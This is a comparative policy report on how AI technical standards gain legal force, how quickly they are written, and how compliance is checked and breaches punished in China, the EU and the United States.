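# AI standards and regulation in China, the EU and the United States compared

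## How technical standards gain legal force in the three systems

A technical standard is a document that describes how to build, test, label or manage something, in enough detail for an engineer to follow it and an inspector to check the result. Committees of specialists usually write standards, and in most fields firms can choose whether to follow them. A law comes from a legislature, or from an authority the legislature has empowered to make rules, and everyone within its scope must obey it. China, the European Union and the United States all use technical standards to govern artificial intelligence (AI), but a company that ignores a standard faces very different consequences in each.

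A technical standard has no legal force unless a statute, a regulator or a contract gives it that force. There is disagreement over whether standards can substitute for legislation. *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2023) gives the main reasons on both sides. Expert bodies can write more precise requirements than a legislature can, but industry has historically driven their work, and a law that relies on weak standards becomes weak itself.

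In China, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes most of the AI safety and security standards. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issues and enforces most of the binding AI rules. It also guides TC260's work on AI, according to *China's Standardization of Artificial Intelligence Security* (2025), a report from SESEC, an EU co-financed project that follows Chinese standardisation. The EU separates writing standards from regulating more than China does. CEN and CENELEC, two standards bodies under private law, set up a joint committee, JTC 21, in June 2021 to write AI standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requests and reviews those standards but does not draft them.

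In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced models together with their developers. Neither NIST nor CAISI can order a company to change a model or keep it off the market.

The Chinese term *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which complicates comparisons with China. SESEC's report uses the two English words interchangeably. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated a draft Chinese standard on data annotation, the tagging of training data, under the title *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*. Its translators note that "safety and security" in the draft includes physical safety, the prevention of disinformation, and the censorship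 of content that criticises Communist Party rule. A Chinese "AI safety standard" may therefore deal largely with political speech.

### China: binding rules above, standards below

SESEC's *Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Security Standards in China* (2024) reports 43 ongoing and planned AI projects at the TC260 committee. Despite that volume, the term "standards-led" fits only the lower half of China's AI governance system.

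In China, statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law rank highest. Binding rules with names like "provisions" and "measures" rank next. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issues them, usually together with other ministries, and since 2021 they have covered recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis (the official term for deepfakes and similar generated content), generative AI services and the labelling of AI content. National standards rank below these rules, followed by non-binding practice guides and broad safety frameworks from the standards committee TC260.

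Chinese law divides national standards into mandatory ones, coded GB (from *guobiao*, "national standard"), and recommended ones, coded GB/T. According to the translation in SESEC's *Standardization Law of People's Republic of China* (2017), firms must implement mandatory standards, while the state encourages them to adopt recommended ones. Nobody may make, sell, import or supply a product or service that fails a mandatory standard. A firm that does so faces civil liability, penalties under product-quality and consumer law, an entry in its credit record and, in serious cases, prosecution. The government may write mandatory standards to protect health, property, national security or the environment, and also to meet "the basic needs of economic and social management", which is a much broader ground. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves them or authorises their approval.

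Content labelling is the clearest example of the layers working together. In March 2025 the CAC and three other agencies issued a labelling measure, available in English as *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Article 4 requires providers whose services could mislead the public to put conspicuous notices on the content those services generate. For images, the notice must go "in appropriate places". To follow that instruction, an engineer needs to know the notice's wording, size and position.

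China's mandatory standard GB 45438-2025 specifies how AI-generated content must be labeled. According to the translation in *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, an image label must contain "AI" or "artificial intelligence" together with "generation" or "synthesis". It must sit at an edge or corner, and its letters must be at least 5% as high as the length of the image's shortest side, so an image of 1,000 by 1,500 pixels needs letters at least 50 pixels high. A video label must appear on the opening frame and last at least two seconds. Audio may carry a spoken label or a rhythm of short, long, short, short, which is Morse code for "AI".

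The same division applies to labels that users do not see. Article 5 of the measure requires providers to record in a file's metadata that the content is synthetic, who produced it and under what reference number. Article 6 requires platforms to check for this record and to label an upload as generated if the metadata confirm it, as possibly generated if only the uploader declares it, and as suspected if the platform only detects traces of AI generation. The standard assigns these legal categories the values 1, 2 and 3 in a metadata field named "AIGC", so that one company's software can read another's labels. Both texts make digital watermarks optional.

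The measure settles matters of policy, such as which services must label content and which agencies act on breaches. It also allows a provider to give a user an unlabelled file on request if the provider explains the user's responsibilities and keeps the logs for at least six months. Article 13 sets no penalty of its own and refers breaches to existing laws and rules. Article 11 requires providers to comply with mandatory national standards, so GB 45438-2025 is binding under both the Standardization Law and the measure.

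Both texts took effect on 1 September 2025. Four days earlier, TC260 had added a practice guide on how to write the metadata into JPEG, PNG and other image formats, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* (2025). Geopolitechs judges that mandatory standards carry nearly the authority of law, and that compliance staff may find them more useful than the legal provisions because they are so concrete. That seems right for labelling, where the standard accompanied a duty to label.

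Most of TC260's AI standards are recommended, and they depend heavily on the rules above them. SESEC's 2024 report matches several to articles of the 2023 measures on generative AI, such as one on training data to Article 7 and one on data annotation to Article 8. Public generative AI services must complete registration before launch, and a recommended standard can bind in practice when a regulator uses it as the test for registration. TC260 wrote GB/T 45654-2025 to support registration. Chinese firms must also disclose which standards they follow, and under the Standardization Law a firm is liable in civil law if its product falls short of a standard it has disclosed, even a recommended one.

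Standards without legal backing have little effect. According to SESEC, experts from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, complained of weak incentives and unclear penalties at a committee meeting in September 2025. They said that many smaller firms comply superficially or ignore the standards.

### The European Union: an optional route to a compulsory end

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but it states many of its requirements in general terms. For example, providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or law enforcement, must run a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product. The Act leaves the details to harmonised standards. The European Commission described this process in its reply to an inquiry opened in September 2025 by the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU bodies.

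1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a standardisation request. It did so for AI in 2023 and issued an amended version in 2025. The request covers ten areas, from risk management and human oversight to cybersecurity, and quality management is one of them.
2. JTC 21 drafts the standard by consensus among experts whom the national standards bodies appoint. Seven Commission officials attend as observers without a vote. Outsiders can comment on the draft during a public enquiry.
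3. The Commission reviews the finished text against the Act and the request. It can refuse a text that many companies already use. It examined the international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, and found it unsuitable because its concept of risk and its overall aim differ from those of the Act.
4. If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Until then the standard has no legal effect under the Act, however many firms have adopted it.
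5. From that moment a provider that follows the standard enjoys a presumption of conformity: authorities must take it that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The presumption of conformity is rebuttable, but public authorities bear the burden of disproving it, according to the European Commission's guidance on AI standards. It applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations" (*Article 40*, in the online edition of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu). An annex to each standard shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements. Article 40 also allows for harmonised standards on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, but the current drafts concern high-risk systems.

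Providers must therefore obey the Act but need not follow the standard. A provider may design its own quality management system and show that it satisfies the Act. Applying harmonised standards can make compliance easier, however, because it lets some product makers skip an outside assessment. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the Act, they may still do so for a product with high-risk AI only if they also apply harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute for them, to all the AI requirements. The amendment also postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the standards were late. Although the standards are optional, the legislators did not think it practical to apply these duties without them.

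Because of this dependence, who writes the standards is disputed. The EU's Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, argued in its complaint to the Ombudsman that the drafting should therefore be as open as law-making, and that a few large companies dominate it. The European Commission answered that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that drafts and minutes may therefore stay confidential. It added that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. That figure comes from a questionnaire run by a JTC 21 task group, and the Commission concedes that it has no official statistics on whom the members represent. The Commission can refuse a standard, and Parliament or a member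 state can object to one after it is cited. But the Commission says it has no power to interfere in the technical content as long as the legal conditions are met.

The Act also provides for common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself. European Commission's *Article 41* allows them only if the Commission has requested a standard, the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights, and no citation of a harmonised standard is expected within a reasonable period. Common specifications also give a presumption of conformity, but a provider that doesn't follow them must justify its solution as at least equivalent, which makes them harder to depart from than an ordinary standard. The Commission must repeal them once it cites a harmonised standard on the same requirements. When it answered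 the Ombudsman, the Commission had no plans to write any, though it was considering guidance to fill the gap.

### The United States: a framework without a duty behind it

The AI RMF is NIST's guide to managing risk inside an organisation. It lists 72 desired outcomes under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. A hospital planning to use a model to flag patients at risk of sepsis might apply it as follows.

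The hospital would keep an inventory of its AI systems under Govern, which covers policies and responsibilities across the whole organisation. Under Map, which covers context, staff would write down what the model is for, who will use it and on which patients. Under Measure they would test its accuracy in conditions like those on the wards, since a model that did well on another hospital's records may do badly on theirs. Under Manage they would act on the results, for example by setting up a way to switch the model off if it starts to behave differently from its intended use. Govern applies throughout the other three functions, and an organisation can repeat the cycle as the system or its use changes.

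The NIST framework is not legally binding by itself. NIST wrote it for voluntary use and has no power to enforce it. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan called it "nonbinding by design" but noted that it resembles the kind of general tool that later, more specific regulation could draw on.

Under the AI RMF, organisations are expected to measure performance and decide how much risk they will accept, but the framework sets no required level of either. It therefore has no pass mark comparable to the one in GB 45438-2025, under which an inspector can measure an image label and fail it. A legislature that made the AI RMF compulsory would still have to decide what counts as a pass. Any legal consequence has to come from another source, such as a contract or one of the state laws that refer to the framework.

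### Where the usual labels mislead

The well-known contrast between horizontal and vertical AI regulation comes from O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan's February 2023 article. A horizontal approach uses one comprehensive regulation for the many effects of AI, and a vertical approach uses separate regulations for particular applications or types of AI. They found that the EU leaned horizontal and China vertical. At the time, the AI Act was still a draft and China's main AI rules dealt with recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. They warned that neither system was purely horizontal or vertical, since the AI Act relied on standards bodies for specific requirements and China used one registry of algorithms across several of its rules.

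Events since then have supported the warning more than the contrast. China's labelling measure takes a fairly horizontal approach, applying to services covered by three earlier regulations, on recommendation, deep synthesis and generative AI. In the EU, the Digital Omnibus moved most of the regulation of AI in machinery into the separate law on machines, which its preamble calls a "sectoral approach". The contrast still describes where each system started, but it is little help in judging the force of a given standard, because horizontal and vertical laws can both make standards compulsory, optional or irrelevant.

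*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025), a later doctoral dissertation, compares the systems by legal force instead. Du coded policy documents from 2017 to 2024 and placed the EU and China among systems with binding regulation, and the US among those that rely on guidance. Binding legislation made up 37.9% of the coded references to regulatory approaches in the Chinese documents. The classification is sound for the top layer of each system but misleading if applied to the standards. Most of TC260's AI standards are recommendations and the EU's harmonised standards are optional, which counting references in documents cannot show.

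The dissertation is also unreliable on details. It names the international standard ISO/IEC 23053 as a harmonised benchmark for certification under the AI Act, but months later the European Commission stated that the Official Journal had not yet cited any standard for the Act. Sorting by instrument rather than by country avoids most of these difficulties.

| Instrument | Author | Legal force | Consequence of ignoring it |
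|---|---|---|---|
| CAC measure (China) | CAC, usually with other ministries | Binding | Penalties under existing laws and rules |
| GB standard, such as GB 45438-2025 | TC260 for AI safety; state authorities issue it | Binding | Ban on supply, penalties, civil or criminal liability |
| GB/T standard | TC260 for AI safety; state authorities issue it | Recommended | None by itself; possible failure at registration, or civil liability if the firm has disclosed that it follows the standard |
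| AI Act (EU) | European Parliament and Council | Binding | Enforcement by the Commission or national authorities |
| Harmonised standard, after citation | JTC 21, at the Commission's request | Optional; gives presumption of conformity | The provider must show compliance by other means |
| Common specification | European Commission | Optional; gives presumption of conformity | The provider must justify an equivalent solution |
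| AI RMF (US) | NIST | Voluntary | None, unless a contract or another law refers to it |

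## How quickly standards are written and changed

The dates only partly support the common view that China's approach to AI rules is faster and more flexible than Europe's. China produces a usable technical text within months and applies duties early, but its national standard on generative AI took about as long to take effect as the EU's first AI Act standard. In the US, NIST writes drafts quickly but has not finished the revision of its main framework that the White House called for in July 2025.

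### China: a working text first, the national standard later

The CAC published a draft of its generative AI measures in April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. It issued the final version in July, and the measures took effect on 15 August 2023. On 29 February 2024, TC260 published a technical document detailing basic security requirements, a type of text it can issue itself. By then, providers had been subject to the measures for half a year.

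The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, covers the same subjects as the technical document but took much longer. State authorities issued it in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025, more than 27 months after the measures came out. In the meantime, providers and regulators could use the technical document, and TC260 had more than a year's experience with it before the national standard appeared.

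TC260 also started with a loose text in its work on grading AI risks. A broad, non-binding framework of September 2025 included the idea of grading them. The committee followed it with a practice guide on the security of AI applications in January 2026 and another on ethics in May. On 15 July 2026, ten months after the framework, it released a draft national standard on grading, which China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) describes.

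The draft grades particular uses of AI. A developer or operator first classifies the use by its setting (such as finance or healthcare), its task (such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling equipment) and the system's capability and autonomy. An appendix lists risks in five domains, from computer systems and information to the physical world, human cognition and ethics. The developer or operator then judges how likely each risk is and how severe its effects would be, and assigns one of five levels: low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major.

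A system's overall risk level is the highest level it receives for any single risk. If a bank grades its lending tool as "general" for the risk of leaking customer data and "major" for the risk of refusing loans unfairly, the whole tool counts as major. This prevents a firm from offsetting its worst risk with lower ones, but it also means that one pessimistic judgement decides the overall level, and two firms could easily judge the same probability differently.

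China Briefing gives 13 September 2027 as the deadline for comments and calls the comment period unusually long. The year is probably a typo, since 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after the draft's release.

### The EU: two missed deadlines and one cited standard

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act*, last updated in October 2026, the original deadline was April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both that deadline and the extended deadline of August, which the Commission set when it amended the request in June 2025.

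Officials had already found problems in February 2025, when about a dozen of them reviewed every draft, according to what the European Commission told the Ombudsman. The problems concerned how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one should cover. The last two are hard to fix one document at a time, because a change to the standard on risk management can force changes in several others.

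In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures, with the aim of having the key standards available in the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out two departures from the normal route:

- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups that normally write the text would receive it for information and final comments.
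- If the public enquiry on a draft went well, the standard could skip the formal vote and go straight to publication. JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, was further along than most. CEN's catalogue entry for the draft, *prEN 18286*, gives 30 October 2025 as the start of the public enquiry and forecasts publication at the end of January 2027. The committee finished about half a year ahead of that forecast. It apparently didn't take the shortcut of skipping the formal approval vote, because CEN's entry for the finished text, *Artificial intelligence*, records that such a vote closed on 11 June 2026.

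Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that EN 18286 had no legal effect until 14 October 2026, when it became applicable through a Commission decision in the Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) had said "This standard changes everything" at the end of July.

The citation of EN 18286, the EU's first standard, came about 41 months after the Commission's first request, but only 27 months after the AI Act's publication in July 2024. Measured from the Act's publication, it was as quick as GB/T 45654-2025. This comparison makes the EU look faster than it was, because JTC 21 had been working since 2021 and EN 18286 covers only one of the ten areas in the request. In October 2026 the European Parliament listed the rest as still under development. EN 18286 took more than eight months from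 the start of enquiry to adoption in July 2026. At that pace, another draft would have needed to enter enquiry by about mid-April 2026 to be ready by the end of the year.

### How the Digital Omnibus moved the deadline

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems in areas such as hiring and law enforcement were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Its duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, were due to apply a year later. By autumn 2025 it was clear that most of the standards would not be ready.

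On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed linking the start of these duties to the availability of support tools, including harmonised standards, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, leads a JTC 21 task group on inclusiveness. An open-ended link would give a slow committee, or the firms with experts on it, some influence over when the duties begin.

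Under the final amendment, the duties for the listed high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months, and those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. Companies can plan around these dates because they are fixed and will change only if legislators act again, even if the standards are delayed further. If some standards are still not ready by then, providers would have to show compliance by their own methods.

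The European Parliament and Council's amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The EU took about eight months to change its law, less time than EN 18286 took to go from enquiry to adoption.

### The US: many drafts and an unfinished revision

NIST described the AI RMF of January 2023 as a "living document" that it would review regularly. On 23 July 2025 the White House released its AI Action Plan, which recommended that NIST revise the framework to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The plan was not an executive order, but NIST treats the revision as an assigned task.

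NIST appears not to have published a revision of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the Action Plan. A notice on the framework's web edition says that a revision is in progress, and slides for an advisory committee dated 27 March still listed it under "Looking Ahead" (NIST, 2026). Organisations therefore still use version 1.0.

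NIST has moved faster on narrower documents. One is a preliminary draft of a profile, a guide that applies a general framework to a particular problem. It adapts NIST's separate Cybersecurity Framework to AI, and covers protecting AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The public could comment on the draft until 30 January 2026, according to the law firm Crowell's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026). Crowell expects that regulators and plaintiffs may use the profile as a benchmark for whether a company took enough care.

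Work on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software tools, was at an earlier stage. By March 2026 CAISI had received about 400 submissions on how to secure agents and had held a workshop on how they use tools, but guidelines on agent security were still to come. NIST was also testing "zero drafts", first texts that it writes, opens to public comment and then submits to the bodies that write formal standards. Committees spend much of their time producing a first draft, so giving them one saves time, but it also gives whoever writes the draft a large say in what the committee discusses.

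### Drafting speed and starting dates

A fast committee does not necessarily mean an early duty, and a slow one need not delay the law. The table separates the two.

| Subject | Law or measure published | First detailed text | Duties apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI services, China | July 2023 | February 2024 | August 2023 |
| Content labelling, China | March 2025 | By March 2025 | September 2025 |
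| High-risk AI, EU | July 2024 | October 2026, for quality management only | December 2027 and August 2028 |
| General-purpose AI models, EU | July 2024 | No standard; a code of practice in July 2025 | August 2025 |
| AI RMF, US | No law | January 2023 | No duty |

China applied its generative AI duties before the details were written, so companies had to find out what the regulator wanted by dealing with it. It issued the labelling rule and standard together and gave companies about six months to adapt, which is easier for engineers. The EU postponed its high-risk duties largely because the details were missing. But providers of general-purpose AI models have had duties since August 2025, and as of October 2026 the Commission had not even requested a standard for these models, according to the European Parliament. The Commission points providers to the code of practice, which does not give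 a presumption of conformity.

The EU's long wait for high-risk rules is partly a choice. Legislators could have let the duties begin in August 2026 and left companies to work out their own methods, roughly as the CAC did in 2023. That would have brought protection sooner, but with more uncertainty for companies and for the national authorities that had to judge them.

### The case for "small, fast, flexible" rules

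Chinese officials call their approach *xiao, kuai, ling*, or "small, fast, flexible". According to Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, it may have worked because each of China's narrow regulations reused and refined tools from earlier ones, and because companies, researchers and government staff together shaped the standards that filled in the details.

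Regulators also learned from the process. When they first met companies about their algorithms in 2022, Sheehan writes, they had only a crude understanding of the technology. Years of designing tests and reviewing the results improved their understanding, and enforcement became more streamlined and reasonable. This seems to be the strongest part of the argument, because a standards committee that quickly copies another country's text would still lack the experience of applying it to hundreds of models.

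According to Sheehan, Chinese companies largely caught up with their American rivals over four years in which China had the world's most burdensome AI rules. Sheehan was responding to a common claim in Washington that regulating AI means falling behind China. When the generative AI measures took effect in mid-2023, the best Chinese models were far behind the best American ones. By early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model good enough that American technology shares lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value.

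Sheehan does not say that regulation caused this. Sheehan thinks talent, capital and computing power matter far more than policy, and over the past year American companies have regained some of their lead because they have more money and chips. The rules also made some firms wait several months for approval after 2023, and led others to give up on generative AI and turn to industrial applications.

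Chinese firms' catch-up is good evidence that heavy regulation and a competitive industry can coexist. It is weaker evidence that speed or flexibility helped, because nobody can observe how those firms would have done under a single slow law or no law. Looking only at the firms that succeeded also leaves out those that turned away, which makes the burden look lighter than it was. A system that writes its rules quickly can still be slow for a company waiting for an answer, since several months is a long time in this industry.

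### What speed costs

Consensus takes time because many people have to agree, so the usual way to speed it up is to require agreement from fewer people. In China, TC260 publishes drafts for comment and recruits drafters through open calls, as it did in July 2026 for guides on finance, healthcare and broadcasting. But the CAC both oversees TC260's work and regulates companies, so a company that objects to a draft is challenging its own regulator.

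EU law gives a formal place in standards work to groups that would otherwise struggle to take part. Four organisations follow JTC 21's work, representing small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and trade unions. The EU partly funds their work on standards of all kinds. The consumer body ANEC, for example, receives about €1.37 million a year. The organisations' influence varies. Small Business Standards chairs the working group on quality and risk management, and ANEC has experts in every group, while the environmental coalition ECOS mostly monitors the work.

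The October 2025 measures weakened this arrangement in two ways. First, most experts on the six late drafts went from writing the text to commenting on it. Second, when a standard skips the formal vote, a flaw that a consumer group finds during the enquiry may still be published, with only a promise to address it in the next version. By then, companies will have built their compliance systems around the first version. CEN-CENELEC responds that every draft still goes through an enquiry open to all stakeholders and that the measures are temporary. The Commission also reviews standards before citing them, though this may not prevent a poor technical choice.

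Outsiders also find it hard to see who is making these choices. On JTC 21's internal platform, even Commission officials can see only which national body appointed an expert, not the expert's employer. The committee's code of conduct restricts participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation. In its complaint to the Ombudsman, Corporate Europe Observatory asked for the affiliations and minutes to be published and for consultants to name the clients they represent.

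The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports no maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of their work before approving it. Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more openness and made several non-binding suggestions. The decision came 14 months after the inquiry opened and six weeks after the citation of EN 18286, too late to affect how JTC 21 wrote that standard.

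In the US, NIST consults widely but needs nobody's agreement, so it can rewrite a text for political reasons more easily than JTC 21 could. The White House wants a revision of the AI RMF, though no new finding about risk prompted it. The revision would change the framework's substance, since one category under the Govern function deals with diversity and inclusion in the teams that manage AI risk. NIST has been slow to make the change, which suggests that a standards body can be slow even when it doesn't need agreement.

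Other changes have gone through quickly. In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium and changed the group's scope, as FedScoop's *A federal AI consortium reemerges with a new name* reported. NIST has also changed its vocabulary. It used the term "AI Program" in slides from March, but on a later web page it describes an "SI Program", for "super intelligence", and says it has over 40 years of expertise in "SI-related research". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a draft that NIST released on 9 November with 39 days for comments, refers to the security of "SI systems".

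A company that uses NIST's guides voluntarily can ignore such edits or keep to an older version. Doing so is harder when a contract or state law refers to the latest version of a NIST text, because an edit by one federal agency then changes what the contract or law requires.

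## How compliance is checked and breaches are punished

Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion wants to offer the public a chatbot built on a language model it has trained itself. In China the company has to satisfy a regulator before launch. In the EU it can launch on its own judgement and answer to the authorities afterwards. In the US no federal agency has to approve the launch, and the company may first hear from one after something has gone wrong.

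### China: an examination before launch

The registration duty applies to generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, a description broad enough to cover most public chatbots. The company applies through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and the national CAC completes the registration. A firm that only builds an app on somebody else's registered model uses a separate procedure, which the local office handles. The app must then display the model's name and registration number. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed national registration, 133 of them in the previous two months, and 955 apps had completed the local procedure, according to the CAC's public notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

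To prepare its application, the company uses GB/T 45654-2025, which is translated into English in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). It tests the training data first. Before collecting from a source, such as a website or an open dataset, the company samples it, and must not collect from it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It samples again after collection and applies the same limit. It then filters all the data and tests both the filtered data and the model's answers.

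| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type (text, images and so on) | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions for human checks and 1,000 for software checks | 90% acceptable in both |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
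| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The risky questions come from a bank of at least 2,000. The pass mark is 90%, so a model can give up to 200 unacceptable answers if testers ask 2,000 questions, or 100 if they ask the minimum of 1,000. An answer is unacceptable if it contains any of 31 listed risks, including incitement to subvert the state, age discrimination, leaked trade secrets and unreliable medical information.

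The question bank must include at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes. The pass mark applies to the total, not to each risk. A model could therefore give unacceptable answers to all 50 questions on one risk and lose only 2.5 percentage points on a full test of 2,000.

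In one refusal test, the chatbot must refuse at least 285 of 300 questions that call for a refusal. In the other, it may refuse no more than 15 of 300 ordinary questions. The ordinary questions must include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about politics.

GB/T 45654-2025 is a recommended standard, and its refusal thresholds appear only in an appendix marked "for reference". Companies will still find the standard hard to avoid, because registration is built around it. A company that used its own test method would have to persuade officials to accept it, while its competitors submitted results in the expected form. Even a company that follows the standard has no equivalent of the EU's presumption of conformity, since nothing in the text obliges the CAC to register a model that passes.

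### Extra checks for companion chatbots

If the chatbot is meant to provide emotional companionship, the company faces further checks under rules on human-like AI services, which the CAC and four other agencies issued in April 2026 and which took effect on 15 July. The rules exempt customer service, work assistants, education and research tools as long as these involve no sustained emotional interaction, according to the full translation in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa.

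Article 22 requires a safety assessment, with a report to the provincial regulator, when a provider launches a companion service, adds companion functions, or makes a major change through new technology, and when the service may put national security or the public interest at risk. An assessment is also required when a service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Because launch already requires an assessment, these thresholds matter mostly for services that are already running, although Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, presents the assessment as a duty that begins at such thresholds.

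The assessment covers the training data, the protection of children and older people, and how the company recognises and helps users in crisis. Each year the provincial regulator reviews the reports on paper. It can order a company that skipped the assessment to complete it, and can inspect the company's premises. App stores must also check the assessment and registration, and refuse, suspend or remove an app that breaks the rules. These checks can catch apps that the state's own inspectors have not found.

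### What happens to companies that fail in China

The CAC often calls a company in for an interview before imposing a formal penalty, giving it a chance to fix the problem, according to Linklaters' *China's 2025 Cybersecurity Law Amendments*. In March 2026, for example, the internet regulator in Wuxi summoned a company that had neither registered its AI app nor carried out the required safety evaluations, MLex reported in *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens* (2026).

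Larger firms have received similar treatment. In April 2026 the CAC named the video editor CapCut, the companion app Maoxiang and the image generator Dreamina AI for failing to label AI-generated content properly, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reported that the measures against them included inquiries, warnings, orders to correct the fault and penalties for the individuals responsible.

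A national campaign that began the same month was much larger. By early July, regulators had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, according to the CAC's own account, carried in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). The campaign's targets included failure to register, weak content filters, missing labels and data poisoning, which is the planting of false or harmful material where AI systems will pick it up. The CAC did not break down the total by type of problem, say how many products it shut down or mention any fines. It did report that Huawei had added a check on registration and labelling to its app store.

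Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 allow higher fines. Operators of critical infrastructure that neglected their security duties previously faced at most 1 million yuan, according to the Library of Congress (2026). They now face between 500,000 and 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) if the consequences are serious, China Daily reported. The amendments also raise fines for failing to remove illegal content, according to Latham & Watkins' *China’s Cybersecurity Law Amendments Increase Penalties, Broaden Extraterritorial Enforcement* (2026). A chatbot company is more likely to commit this offence than the infrastructure one.

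Even 10 million yuan would be about 0.01 per cent of this company's annual turnover. Fines under the rules on companion services are smaller, at most 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 if the breach harms someone's life or health. The greater threat to a large company is that regulators can order its service offline. Individuals can also face criminal prosecution. According to Chambers, the founder of Alien Chat, an AI companion service, is being prosecuted over pornographic content that the service generated.

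### The European Union: self-assessment first, large fines later

In the EU the same company needs no licence to launch its chatbot. As the provider of a general-purpose AI model, it must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. It must also make sure users know they are talking to an AI. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the model and can also supervise the chatbot, because the same company made both. If another firm had built the chatbot on the model, national authorities would normally supervise it.

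More checks apply if the company sells its chatbot as a tool for ranking job applicants. Hiring is one of the high-risk uses for which legislators postponed the duties to December 2027. From then on, the company itself will have to test the tool against the AI Act's requirements and sign a declaration that it complies. Outside certification bodies, which the Act calls notified bodies, mainly assess AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, and some biometric systems. National authorities can later ask for the tool's documentation, test the tool, and order the company to correct it or take it off the market.

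The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models during the first year of their duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million for one infringement. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. The actual fine depends on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The Commission must also take into account any commitments the company made under the voluntary code of practice.

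The Commission has hardly used these powers. In early December 2026 it was still only planning its first formal investigations, according to Reuters. The threat of fines of up to €300 million may change how companies behave before any are imposed, but nobody yet knows how often the Commission will impose them or whether courts will uphold its decisions.

### The United States: no penalty for ignoring the framework

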